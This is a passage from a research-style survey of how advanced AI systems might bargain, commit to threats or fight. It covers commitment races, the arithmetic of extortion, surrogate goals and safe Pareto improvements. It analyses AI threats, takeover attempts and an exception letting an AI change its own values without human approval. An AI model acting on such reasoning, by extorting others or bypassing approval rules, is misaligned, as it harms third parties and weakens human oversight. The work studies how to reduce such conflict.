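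Taking this risk can be rational. Suppose that A and B are dividing a prize of 100, and each can lock in a demand for 55 or stay flexible. If both stay flexible, they split the prize evenly. If only one locks in, the other takes 45, which is still better than war.

| | B stays flexible | B locks in 55 |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays flexible** | 50 each | A gets 45, B gets 55 |
| **A locks in 55** | A gets 55, B gets 45 | War, worth 40 to each |

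This is a version of Chicken, the game in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Locking in raises A's payoff by 5 if B stays flexible and lowers it by 5 if B also locks in, so A does better by locking in whenever it thinks B is more likely than not to stay flexible. If each thinks there is a 60% chance that the other will stay flexible, both lock in and they fight. This is the worst outcome in the table, even though each made the best choice given its beliefs.

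In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), DiGiovanni argues that many people who doubt that AGIs would fight reason that smart agents would avoid conflict because it is bad for everybody in hindsight. This overlooks that an agent has to choose with the information it has at the time. If it waits to see the other agent's demand, it gives up the chance to influence that demand.

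### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, worries that strategic incentives will push AI systems to commit as early as they can. The argument is about "consequentialists", meaning agents that consider only the expected results of their actions and don't care how their options came about. Kokotajlo calls such agents bullies because they make threats whenever they expect the victim to give in without retaliating, and cowards because they usually give in to credible threats when doing so would harm them least. Among such agents, whoever commits first can largely dictate terms to everyone who learns of the commitment before making their own.

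Whether an agent commits "first" here depends on how little it knows about the other when it commits, not on when it does so. If A can predict what B is going to do, B's commitment can influence A even before B has made it. Each agent therefore has an incentive to commit before it has thought or learned much about the other, even though they would collectively benefit from learning more before committing.

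Such haste is dangerous even for agents that only want to protect themselves. In Kokotajlo's example, two AGIs each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them, but they define bullying slightly differently. One considers it bullying to demand more than the *Nash bargaining solution*, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution*, which gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. When they meet years later, these commitments lock them into all-out war.

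The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions can recommend different splits. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units, B has no use for more than 50 of them, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The Nash solution gives each side 50, which maximizes the product of their shares. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution divides the units in proportion to the most each side could get, which is 100 for A and 50 for B, so A gets about 67 and B about 33. If A has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and B to the Nash rule, their demands add up to about 117 units, and each considers the other's demand unfair.

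One objection is that such agents would foresee the problem and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to commit early works against the thinking that would reveal the problem. Another objection is that brutal threats and costly fights are fairly rare among humans. Kokotajlo answers that humans can hardly commit themselves to anything for life, whereas an AGI could rewrite its own code. As a toddler, one of his friends used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but the threat was harmless because she couldn't commit to it. He adds that an AGI might be harder to retaliate against, and that it might care less about its reputation if it expects to meet few other powerful agents.

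These replies show that human experience is a poor guide to how AGIs would bargain, but AGIs' differences from people could also make them more peaceful. Kokotajlo describes the post's claims as vaguely stated and weakly held, and does not consider disastrous commitments the default outcome. He still suggests that solving bargaining might matter more than giving AI the right values.

### When threats pay

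The same kind of calculation applies to threats. Suppose a threatener gains 100 if the target concedes, and loses 20 by carrying out the threat if the target refuses. If the target concedes with probability q, the expected value of the threat is 100q − 20(1 − q), which is positive when q is above 1/6. If the threatener lost only 1 by carrying out the threat, a 1% chance of concession would be enough. Threats that the threatener loses little by carrying out can therefore be worth making even against targets that nearly always refuse.

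This assumes the threatener can credibly commit to pay the 20 after a refusal. A partial improvement in the technology for making such commitments could do harm. Suppose only 10% of targets currently believe such threats and concede, so threats aren't worth making and nobody makes any. If better methods of commitment raise the figure to 60%, threats become very profitable, and they are carried out against the 40% of targets who don't concede. If every target believed the threats and conceded, none would be carried out, though the threateners would get whatever they asked for. Clifton therefore warns that making AI commitments somewhat more credible could increase the losses from conflict, even if perfect credibility would reduce them.

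A target can try to protect itself by refusing all threats. If the threatener knows this, q is zero and it expects to lose 20 by making the threat, so it has no reason to make it. The policy works only on threateners that learn of it in time and believe it. A threatener that thinks there is more than a 1/6 chance that the target is bluffing will go ahead anyway. If a threatener bound itself to carry out the threat before it learned anything about the target, refusal cannot deter it, and the target suffers the full harm.

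Whether refusal is still the best policy depends on how common undeterrable threateners are and how much harm they can do. Suppose a target faces 100 potential threateners, each of which wants a concession worth 100, and 3 of them cannot be deterred. If the target gives in to everyone, it loses 10,000. If it refuses and each executed threat does harm worth 1,000, it loses only 3,000. If the harm is 10,000 per threat, it loses 30,000 by refusing, and giving in looks better. This comparison understates the losses from giving in, because a target known for conceding would attract more threateners. But it shows why the possibility of astronomical suffering is such a problem for a policy of refusal. If the threatened harm is large enough, the damage done by a few undeterrable threateners exceeds what the target gains by deterring the rest.

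### Whether more capable agents would avoid war

AI systems might have ways of making peace that human governments lack. A system could copy itself and let a rival inspect the copies until the rival is satisfied that it understands them. If inspection showed each side the other's true strength, they could divide the prize according to each side's chance of winning instead of fighting. To make the agreement last, they could jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry it out, which Clifton calls a "value handshake". On this view, the conflicts in Fearon's model come from human limitations that sufficiently capable agents would overcome.

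Game theory supports part of this objection. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Programs that can read each other's code can avoid mutual defection. If each contains the rule "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, otherwise defect", they cooperate, and neither gains by switching to defection. A theorem by Kalai and colleagues, which Clifton cites, covers a much wider class of games. If agents have no private information, can make commitments conditional on each other's commitments and can randomise jointly, they can reach in equilibrium any efficient outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure alone.

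Agents may also reveal private information voluntarily. If agents can prove how strong they are, the strongest will do so to get better terms. Those that stay silent then look weaker, so the next strongest has a reason to prove its strength too, and so on. This process fails if the proof would also expose something that a rival could exploit, such as a secret weapon. AI systems might get around this by letting their copies inspect one another and report only what the two sides need for a deal. Clifton cites a proof that an efficient equilibrium always exists for agents capable of such conditional disclosure and commitment.

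All of this depends on agents having the necessary abilities when they need them. AI systems may become capable of starting a destructive war before they can inspect a rival's inner workings or design trustworthy successors. Even if they could build more transparent successors, doing so might give a less scrupulous rival time to get ahead. Clifton finds this most plausible in the early stages of a transition in which several AI systems have comparable power. Some limits may be permanent. Resource-intensive simulations may be the only way to find out how willing a vast civilisation of AIs is to fight, and a rival might be unable to verify that it had received the real information.

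The objection also assumes that no agent has preferences that make war attractive. A spiteful agent loses less from war because it values the other side's losses, and an unforgiving agent may prefer punishing the other side endlessly to accepting any settlement but its own. Clifton thinks it unlikely that an agent would lose nothing from war. Milder versions of these preferences, or a taste for gambling, could still shrink the bargaining range enough for ordinary uncertainty to lead to war. Greater intelligence would help such an agent act on its preferences but wouldn't change them.

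A further assumption is that the agents will agree on which peaceful outcome to choose. DiGiovanni distinguishes collective action problems, where everyone wants the same better outcome and only needs a way to reach it, from bargaining problems, where each side wants a different one. Conditional commitments solve the prisoner's dilemma because both players are content with mutual cooperation, but they do not settle who gets 55 and who gets 45 in an unequal split. Better technology may help agents overcome natural obstacles, but in a bargaining problem each agent's obstacle is another agent, whose abilities may also be growing.

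### Fair demands and their limits

People often reply that an agent should make a fair demand and reject unfair ones, with a probability that rises with how unfair they are. In the version of Chicken above, suppose A considers 50 fair and B demands 55. If A accepts with probability q, B can expect 55q + 40(1 − q), which is less than 50 as long as q is below two-thirds. A can therefore accept just under two-thirds of the time and still leave B worse off than if B had asked for 50.

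This is a good policy against a B that works out A's policy and responds to it. But if B has already locked in its demand, they fight about a third of the time. DiGiovanni points out that an agent following this policy deliberately doesn't adjust its demand to the other side's, to avoid being exploited, and that the other side may reason the same way. The problem would disappear if nearly all powerful agents adopted the policy and shared one idea of fairness, but DiGiovanni sees no strong reason to expect this. The best way to bargain depends on the opponent, so AI systems that have dealt with different opponents may settle on different methods, however capable they are.

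DiGiovanni has a similar reservation about a proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Each side first proposes the outcome it considers fair. If the other refuses, it offers outcomes that are increasingly worse for itself and also slightly worse for the other side, until their offers meet. The result wastes something but avoids war, and neither side gains by exaggerating what it considers fair. But an AI that expects its rival to back down may refuse to take part for fear that a guaranteed way out of war would make the rival bolder. To reassure it, the rival would have to prove that it would not have demanded more under other circumstances, which may be harder to verify than an ordinary promise.

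Some decision theorists hope that agents can do without early commitments. An *updateless* agent follows the policy it would have chosen before it learned about its situation, so it can think at length and still ignore any information that would weaken its bargaining position. DiGiovanni grants that this could prevent foolish commitments, such as those made by an agent that never considered some impartial way of dividing the prize. But two updateless agents would each ignore what the other demands, which returns them to a game of Chicken. If they started with different beliefs about each other, both may refuse to back down.

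*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), argues instead that there is no race, because an agent only has to commit before it examines the other side, and it can delay that examination as long as it likes. The post also proposes graded punishments, so that a small overlap between demands does only a little damage. If both sides demand 51% of a pie, each gets 47%. If both demand 60%, each gets 20%, and if both demand two-thirds, each gets nothing.

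A few days later, the post's author reported a possibly fatal flaw in this reasoning. An agent might gain by making an exception for rivals that committed to an extreme demand without knowing about the exception. Giving in to them avoids a fight and doesn't seem to encourage more such demands, since these rivals could not have counted on it. But if many agents reason this way, those that commit blindly to extreme demands do better, so agents again have a reason to race to commit.

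A more practical version of the objection is that people could leave these problems to AI systems that understand bargaining better than they do. The Center on Long-Term Risk agrees that aligned and highly capable assistants would be better able to solve them. It replies that alignment may fail before such assistants exist, that early systems could lock in bad ways of bargaining, and that a fast, competitive transition might leave little time to think. These are reasons to avoid early irreversible commitments, but it does not follow that people today can work out how much an AGI should demand.

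### From possibility to frequency

The models show that fully rational agents can fight and under which conditions, but not how often those conditions will hold. In the game of Chicken, small changes to the payoffs make a large difference to when an agent should lock in its demand. With demands of 55, locking in was worthwhile if the other side was more likely than not to stay flexible. If war left both sides with nothing, an agent would have to be at least 90% sure that the other side would stay flexible. With demands of 59 and the original payoff from war, a 10% chance would be enough, because giving in would then yield only 41, barely more than war. Nobody knows which of these numbers would best describe a dispute between AI systems, or whether the dispute would resemble Chicken at all.

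Research on human war has a related limit. Gartzke argues in *War Is in the Error Term* that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether a particular dispute ends in war is partly a matter of chance. He compares explaining an individual war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. If an outside observer could tell which disputes would lead to war, the parties could often tell too and would adjust their demands to avoid it. Even a correct model of AI conflict might therefore be unable to predict individual wars. Estimating how common they are would require a record of many disputes between powerful AI systems, which does not exist.

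Researchers disagree about how large the danger is, and the models cannot settle the question. In 2021, the Center on Long-Term Risk thought catastrophic conflict was more likely than many longtermists believed, but it acknowledged that "some very smart people disagree" and did not attempt a full argument. DiGiovanni expects smart agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, and objects mainly to how confidently others rule it out.

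## Formal proposals for making conflict less harmful

Some researchers study whether an AI system and its rival can make a failed negotiation less destructive without either changing its demands. This is promising for reducing s-risks because the suffering in a threat is often only a means of pressure, and something harmless might exert the same pressure.

### Surrogate goals

A *surrogate goal* is a goal added to an agent so that threats target something its principal (the person or organisation it acts for) does not care about. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* credits Caspar Oesterheld with proposing the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and notes that Yudkowsky independently considered a similar one. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017) named the idea and illustrated it with a deliberately silly example, in which someone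 who fears death threats comes to care even more about preventing the creation of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. An extortionist can then threaten to make the sphere instead, and if the person refuses and the threat is carried out, nobody dies.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Bob has an AI agent make some of his decisions, and Alice threatens to run negative advertisements about his business unless the agent gives her what she wants. Suppose, for illustration, that she wants an asset worth 200 to her, that the advertisements would cost her 100 and Bob 500, and that the agent concedes 80% of the time. Alice's expected gain from making the threat is then 0.8 × 200 − 0.2 × 100 = 140. Bob's expected loss from the advertisements is 0.2 × 500 = 100, on top of an 80% chance of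 losing the asset.

Bob now makes his agent treat Alice burning 100 of her own money as just as bad as Alice spending 100 on advertisements. If she threatens to burn the money, the agent still concedes 80% of the time and she still expects 140. When the agent refuses, she burns the money and Bob's business is unharmed.

This works only if the agent takes the new threat as seriously as the old one. Burnt money does Bob no harm, so he may want the agent to refuse more often. But if the agent concedes to the surrogate threat only half the time, Alice expects 0.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 100 = 50 from making that threat, so she goes back to threatening advertisements.

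| What Alice threatens | How often the agent concedes | Alice's expected gain | Bob's expected harm from advertisements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisements | 80% | 140 | 100 |
| Burning money, which the agent takes equally seriously | 80% | 140 | 0 |
| Burning money, which the agent takes less seriously | 50% | 50 | 100, because she returns to advertisements |

An AI system that cares about suffering could also adopt a surrogate goal, so that a rival would threaten to waste computing power on a meaningless calculation instead of creating minds in agony. Surrogate goals change only what happens when the target refuses. As Baumann acknowledges, they do not stop extortion itself, because a target that concedes still gives up resources.

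If the agent is equally concerned about both threats, Alice has no reason to prefer burning money to running advertisements. One remedy is to give the surrogate threat a small discount. DiGiovanni calls a target's policy *concession-equivalent* if the target concedes to a surrogate threat as often as it would to an equally credible threat against its original goal that cost the threatener very slightly more to carry out. If burning 99 affects the agent as much as spending 100 on advertisements, Alice expects 140.2 from the surrogate threat and prefers it. This changes only how the agent responds to threats and doesn't require a new desire.

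Another remedy is to concede less often to the original threat. If the agent gives in to the threat of advertisements only 70% of the time, that threat is worth 110 to Alice and the surrogate threat 140. But a threatener who overlooks the surrogate goal will still threaten advertisements, and will carry out the threat 30% of the time instead of 20%. Oesterheld and colleagues mention this as the main drawback of changing how an agent responds to ordinary threats.

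### Credibility and neutrality

Alice must also believe that the agent has the surrogate goal. If she thinks there is a 5% chance that it is a bluff and the agent would ignore her, she expects a concession only 76% of the time. Threatening to burn 100 is then worth 128 to her, less than the 140 she expects from threatening advertisements. The agent could raise her expectation to 140 again by accepting a threat to burn 50 as equivalent. At 10% doubt, the agent would have to accept a threat to burn only about 14. Above 12.5%, she would prefer to threaten advertisements even if the other threat required her to risk nothing.

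DiGiovanni suggests discounts of this kind to compensate threateners for the risk that a surrogate threat won't work. But the discounts also make extortion more profitable. If the surrogate goal is genuine, a threat to burn 50 is worth 150 to anyone who trusts it, so Bob would attract more threats than before.

Baumann points out that an agent with a surrogate goal has a reason to keep it secret, because disclosing it invites threats against it. He therefore thinks it is easier to announce the goal before adopting it, or to build it into an AI system from the start. A threatener might then verify the goal by running a faithful simulation of the system. If verification fails, the threatener will probably threaten the original goal, as it would have done without the surrogate.

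He also argues that a surrogate goal should be *threatener-neutral*, meaning that it makes threats neither more nor less attractive. If it makes them less attractive, threateners may punish agents for adopting it by acting against their original goal. If it makes them more attractive, it helps extortionists gain resources. Neutrality is hard to maintain because circumstances change. Threatening to make a platinum sphere is legal, unlike a death threat, and advances in mining could make the sphere cheaper.

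The target may not know how attractive each threat is to the threatener. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models a threatener who privately knows what carrying out each threat would cost, for instance in reputation. Suppose Alice secretly owns a newspaper and can run the advertisements for 60. Threatening to run them is worth 148 to her, so she ignores a surrogate goal that assumes they cost 100. The agent could treat burning 60 as equivalent to the advertisements, but then threateners without a newspaper could also threaten to burn 60 instead of spending 100. Spite causes a similar problem, because a threatener who enjoys Bob's losses gets a satisfaction from the advertisements that burning money doesn't provide.

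Several other details can go wrong:

- **Side effects.** An agent that hates burnt money might neglect its real work to prevent accidental fires. Baumann suggests choosing something that almost never occurs naturally, or a goal that becomes active only when someone makes a threat. The second option requires a way to tell threats from offers of trade, which he considers difficult.
- **Combined threats.** Alice might threaten to burn money *and* run advertisements to put the agent under more pressure. A surrogate goal without an upper limit makes this less likely, since she can raise the stakes by threatening to burn more.
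- **Several targets.** A death threat against one person also puts pressure on that person's relatives. If each relative has adopted a different surrogate goal, no single surrogate threat affects them all, and the extortionist may prefer the death threat. Everyone would need to choose surrogate goals that overlap in the same way as their original goals, which is a difficult coordination problem.

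According to Baumann, Yudkowsky objects that the arrangement is unstable. An agent that truly cares about platinum spheres has the same reason to protect that goal with another surrogate, or to delete it so that nobody can threaten it. Baumann replies that designers could make the agent value keeping its modified goals, though he admits that it is unclear how to do this. An updateless agent might not need the modification at all. If responding to surrogate threats is part of the best policy for its original goals, it will follow that policy without changing what it wants.

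### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are a special case of *safe Pareto improvements* (SPIs). An SPI is a change to how agents bargain that makes no party worse off (a "Pareto improvement"), whatever their original strategies. It is "safe" because nobody has to predict how the bargaining would have gone.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduces safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) with an example of two imaginary countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert with oil under it. Each parliament appoints a commission of experts to decide what to do, because it trusts their judgment more than its own. A commission can demand the desert or refrain, and it can send an army or not. If an armed country meets an unarmed one, the armed country gains 5 and the unarmed one loses 5, so both arm. They then face the following game.

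| | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland demands** | War, −3 each | Aliceland gets 2, Bobbesia gets 0 |
| **Aliceland refrains** | Aliceland gets 0, Bobbesia gets 2 | 1 each |

If both countries stayed unarmed, the payoffs would be the same except that two conflicting demands would lead to a harmless standoff worth 1 to each. The parliaments can replace war with the standoff in three steps:

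1. Each parliament tells its commission to choose only between demanding and refraining *without* an army.
2. Each tells its commission to treat the standoff as if it were worth −3, the value of war, for example by paying the experts accordingly.
3. Each makes its instruction conditional on a matching one from the other country. Otherwise its commission will demand the desert with an army.

The commissions face the same numbers as before, so they have the same reasons to demand or refrain. Whenever they would have gone to war, they now end up in a standoff, and each country gets 1 instead of −3.

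The second step looks strange, since each parliament makes its own experts dread a fairly good outcome. Without it, demanding the desert would be worth at least as much to a commission as refraining, whatever the other side did, and bargaining would change completely. One country might then expect to do worse than in the original game and refuse to take part.

In the game's symmetric equilibrium, each commission demands the desert with probability 1/4, so war breaks out one time in 16 and each country's expected payoff is 0.75. The new instructions would raise that payoff to 1. The parliaments can agree to them without doing this calculation, even if they disagree about what will happen. Suppose each believes its own commission will demand the desert and the other will back down. Each then expects 2, and no fixed division can satisfy both, because every peaceful outcome is worth only 2 in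 total. Both can still accept the new instructions, which leave them no worse off if they are right and help them if they are wrong.

The formal definition follows the same steps. Let Γ be the original game, Π(Γ) the outcome if the representatives play it, and u the payoffs of the original players. The players may instruct their representatives to play a different game Γˢ, with fewer options and altered payoffs. Γˢ is an SPI on Γ if

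u(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ u(Π(Γ)) with certainty,

where the inequality must hold for every player. The payoffs on both sides are those that the original players care about, so the standoff counts as 1 even though the commissions treat it as −3.

Oesterheld and Conitzer need two assumptions about the representatives to establish anything "with certainty". First, representatives never choose a *strictly dominated* option, meaning one that does worse than some other option whatever the other side does. Removing such options also doesn't affect their choices. Second, once such options are gone, representatives play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and in the scale and zero point of each player's payoffs. The paper proves that a new game is an SPI exactly when each outcome of the old game corresponds to outcomes in the new one that are at least as good for everybody.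 Deciding whether a game has an SPI under these two assumptions is NP-complete, so no known method can do it quickly for all large games.

Both assumptions could fail for advanced AI. Names can matter, as when two people who need to meet in a city but cannot communicate both go to its most famous landmark. An AI system might also handle a standoff differently from a war even after its principal tells it to treat them alike, which is one reason Oesterheld and colleagues have tested surrogate goals on language models. The assumption about dominated options holds only if representatives cannot make further commitments of their own, but the commitments that powerful AI systems might make are a large part of the danger.

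Some SPIs require only one side to change its instructions. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, two owners' robots choose between two projects and share a resource that the second robot manages. The first robot would always do better by stealing the resource, so the second guards it closely, which slows both down. The first owner forbids their robot to steal and adjusts its payoffs so that it faces the same choice between projects as before. The second robot then stops guarding the resource, and each owner's payoff rises by at least 1 whichever projects the robots choose.

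A change of this kind still depends on the other side believing it. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study promises that anyone can check afterwards by watching what the players do. Checking such a promise would be easier than verifying an AI system's goals. In one version, the players commit to act in the real game according to the result of a *token game*, whose moves have no consequences in themselves. They then play the token game, followed by the real one.

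*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) adds side payments and bets with outsiders to token games. In a game of Chicken, for example, a crash might cost each driver 9, while any other outcome is worth a combined 6. The drivers agree to settle by token game and never actually crash. They also sell a contract in advance. If the token game ends in a crash, they pay the contract's holder the 24 they saved by not really crashing, so each still loses 9 and has the same reason as before to avoid that result. A buyer who expects each driver to refuse to swerve one time in six would pay up to 24/36, or about 0.67, for the contract, and the drivers keep this money whatever happens.

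In this example, the method works only if the drivers can transfer value freely, bind themselves to the result and avoid any contact with the buyer that might change how they play. In tests on 50,000 randomly generated games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 options, payments made SPIs considerably more common and more valuable than earlier methods did. Because the payoffs were random, these tests are weak evidence of how often a dispute between real AI systems would allow an SPI.

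### Renegotiation and simulated conflict

Aliceland and Bobbesia had no beliefs about how their commissions would play. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) ask whether players who have such beliefs, and who choose whatever they expect to be best for themselves, would want to use SPIs. The players are in a *program game*, in which each submits a computer program that reads the other's program and then chooses an action.

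A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) can be defined more generally as a transformation f that turns any pair of programs p into a new pair f(p). If U gives the players' payoffs, f is an SPI when U(f(p)) ≥ U(p) for every possible p and at least one player does strictly better for some p. This definition covers changes other than rewriting a representative's payoffs.

Their main example is a *renegotiation program*, which wraps a player's original program in an extra procedure:

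1. It checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If not, it does whatever the original program would do.
2. If so, it works out how the two original programs would act against each other.
3. If the result is wasteful, each program proposes an outcome that is at least as good for both players.
4. If the proposals match, the programs carry them out. If not, they act as the original programs would have done.

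Suppose two AI assistants are arranging a meeting, with three possible time slots. The first is worth 3 to player 1 and 1 to player 2, the second is worth 1 to player 1 and 3 to player 2, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants pick different slots, there is no meeting and both players get nothing. This can happen if each player submits a program that always picks their favourite slot, believing that the other will probably give way. With renegotiation programs, both players could make the same demands but fall back on the third slot if the demands clash.

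In *simulated conflict*, the parties bargain as they otherwise would, but their fallback if they fail to agree is to simulate the war and honour the result. DiGiovanni mentions single combat, in which two champions fight in place of their armies, as a possible historical precedent, though with important differences. In the earlier model of a war over a prize of 100, where the odds are even and each side loses 10 by fighting, a real war is worth 40 to each side and a simulated one is worth 50.

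A simulated war can replace a real one even when both sides are too optimistic to accept any peaceful split. Suppose the prize is worth 100, fighting would leave each side 10 worse off, and each side believes it has a 65% chance of winning. Each then expects 65 from a fair simulation and 55 from a real war, so both would choose the simulation. They would have to trust the simulation to reproduce the true odds, which may require them to reveal secret weapons or plans. Each side must also commit in advance to handing over the prize if it loses.

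The fallback can itself be a conflict, as long as both sides prefer it to the original one. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, two agents are negotiating over the values of a successor AI. One insists on a 50% share, and the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. Their demands are incompatible, so the device would go off. If both add a renegotiation step, they can keep the same demands but agree that, if negotiation fails, each will try to take over without doomsday devices. An agreement not to create suffering minds as a weapon could be very valuable for reducing s-risks, even if the AI systems go on fighting.

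### Disagreement over which SPI to use

Both players in the scheduling example want to avoid missing each other, but player 1 prefers the first slot as the fallback and player 2 prefers the second. If each player's program accepts only that player's preferred fallback, the proposals never match and the meeting fails. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the *SPI selection problem*. It could recreate the bargaining problem that SPIs were supposed to avoid.

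DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution in which each program announces a set of acceptable fallbacks, and the players carry out one that appears in both sets. Player 1 can include the first slot and everything worse than it for both players, which avoids losing the meeting if player 2 is less generous than hoped. Each program can also adjust its set after reading the other's program. Otherwise, a player that included a modest fallback in case its opponent was stubborn might end up with that fallback against an opponent that would have accepted something better.

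They prove that, under certain assumptions, each player expects to do at least as well with a particular set of fallbacks as without them. An outcome is efficient if nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. If everyone adds the fallbacks, each player gets at least its lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes, so no player ends up worse off than if it had fully conceded to the others' demands. In the scheduling example, this guarantees each player a payoff of 1, the value of meeting at the other's favourite time.

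The reasoning is that such a fallback doesn't reward aggression. If player 1 offers an outcome that is no better for player 2 than a full concession would have been, player 2 gains nothing by forcing the negotiation to fail. A better fallback for player 2 could tempt it to reject player 1's favourite outcome, so the guarantee goes no further. The paper also shows that players don't always have an incentive to go beyond this point.

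The theorem's guarantee helps most in the catastrophic conflicts that motivate work on s-risks, and least in moderately wasteful ones. If two agents are dividing a resource worth 100 and either could end up with all of it, full concession is worth 0. A war that leaves each with 40 already satisfies the guarantee, so the theorem gives them no protection from it. But if carrying out a threat would inflict a loss of 10,000 on its target, a guarantee of 0 removes nearly all of the harm.

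It also depends on several assumptions, which DiGiovanni examines in the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 research agenda.

The first assumption is that agents commit simultaneously, or at least independently of one another. A commitment race would violate it. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work in which the core argument doesn't seem to need this assumption, but adds that this result needs a more careful check.

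The second concerns *beliefs about agents that opt out*. An agent must be confident that others won't bargain harder against it because it is willing to use an SPI. The justification is that the agent can offer the fallback only to rivals that don't bargain harder, so a rival would lose the offer by doing so. But a rival might see only that the agent uses SPIs, conclude that such agents are easy targets, and demand more. The 2025 paper also has a flaw. One of its algorithms offers the fallback unconditionally to any rival that uses the same kind of renegotiation, so such a rival has little to lose by bargaining harder. DiGiovanni thinks a conditional offer would solve this but has yet to confirm it formally.

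The third is *verifiable counterfactual behaviour*. Each agent must be able to check what the other would have done if it had faced a different program. Reading a short program may reveal this, but a large neural network can behave in ways that even its developers fail to predict. A surrogate goal might avoid this difficulty, though whether it would is an open question. If the principal leaves all the bargaining to the agent, rivals would only need to verify that the agent has the goal.

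The proof also assumes that players will include an additional fallback if they expect to do equally well with or without it. This is reasonable if including it has no drawbacks, but even a small drawback or suspicion could lead them to leave it out.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld's random games give some idea of how serious the selection problem is for different methods. When players changed their representatives' payoffs, as Aliceland and Bobbesia did, they tended to face easier choices between SPIs than when they used token games. Allowing payments made the choice harder, because the players could then also argue about how to divide the gains. Methods that create more SPIs can therefore make it harder to agree on one.

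### Higher demands when conflict costs less

An agent that expects failed negotiations to do less harm may demand more. In the game of Chicken from the previous section, locking in a demand for 55 was risky because if both agents did so, the resulting war left each with 40. Suppose a simulated war worth 50 to each replaces the real one. Locking in is then better whatever the rival does, because it yields 55 instead of 50 against a flexible rival and 50 instead of 45 against one that has also locked in.

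If both sides abide by the simulation's result, they get 50 each and do little harm. But a rival that could have locked in 55 against a flexible opponent now gets only 50, so it may refuse to take part. If it refuses and has locked in its demand, the agent that became more aggressive ends up fighting a real war.

Other parties will therefore want assurance that taking part in an SPI won't expose them to higher demands. DiGiovanni describes two conditions they might impose. Under *participation independence*, an agent makes the same demands as it would if the other side did not take part, so the other side cannot weaken its own bargaining position by joining. Under *foreknowledge independence*, an agent makes the same demands as it would if it had known in advance that the other side would not take part.

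The agent in the game of Chicken can satisfy the first condition but not the second. Suppose it expects most rivals to accept simulated war and therefore commits to demanding 55 whether or not its rival takes part. If it had known that this rival would refuse, it would have stayed flexible and settled for 45, so the prospect of an SPI has made a real war more likely.

In the 2025 model, participation independence and the assumptions about beliefs are enough to make agents prefer SPIs. DiGiovanni finds the case for foreknowledge independence less clear, although some researchers consider it important because it ensures that giving an AI system an SPI would not make it more dangerous to systems that don't use them. If rivals insist on this condition, the order in which developers set an agent's surrogate goal and its demands could matter a great deal. An agent that adopts a surrogate goal before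 deciding what to demand will want to avoid threats against that goal, which gives it a reason to keep its demands moderate. If developers fix its demands first, knowing that a surrogate goal will protect them later, they have less reason for restraint.

Oesterheld has identified a related gap in the original justification for SPIs. An SPI makes everyone better off than some default, but this doesn't prove that it is better than every other option. Aliceland might do better still by ordering its commission to demand the desert with an army and announcing this before Bobbesia can respond. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that the new instructions can be stable, meaning that neither country gains by departing from them if the other doesn't. But many other pairs of instructions are stable too, including some in which one country backs down. The more general definition addresses part of the gap by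 requiring an improvement on *every* pair of programs the players might have used.

### Whether AI systems would use SPIs unaided

If SPIs benefit everyone, AI systems capable of causing a catastrophe will probably discover and use them without help, according to DiGiovanni. The case for working on SPIs now is that this is not certain, the possible losses are enormous, and early mistakes could remove the option before more capable systems can use it. DiGiovanni calls this last risk *lock-out* and distinguishes two forms.

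*Incentive lock-out* happens when agents can still use an SPI but no longer want to. For example, an early AI system might commit to high demands before adopting a surrogate goal, and its rivals might then refuse to cooperate because it set those demands with nothing at stake.

*Implementation lock-out* happens when an agent cannot use an SPI. DiGiovanni imagines developers who forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval, as a precaution against misalignment. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone, nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot reach any humans, and thinks it would add very little risk of misalignment. That may be optimistic, because the system would have to judge whether a change counted as a surrogate goal and whether humans were really out of reach, and a mistake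 about either could defeat the purpose of the rule.

Even if nobody rules out SPIs, AI systems might adopt them too late to prevent the first conflicts. The agenda puts less emphasis on this risk because asking AI companies to keep SPIs possible is less controversial than asking them to build SPIs in. DiGiovanni hopes to give companies a short checklist of risk factors, but concedes that it might not help much if most of the danger comes from commitment races, or if telling people and AI systems about SPIs would be enough to prevent the mistakes.

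The other plans are to test whether current models recommend commitments that would rule out SPIs, and to prepare AI systems to help with the theory. DiGiovanni's informal impression is that current models mostly reason poorly about SPIs, even when given a lot of background material. It is unclear how well these failures predict those of later models. Trying to correct current models' failures could also have large unintended effects on how models bargain, so the agenda focuses on clear errors, such as misunderstanding what an SPI is or making an irreversible commitment without considering the alternatives.

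## Experiments on how AI agents bargain and cooperate

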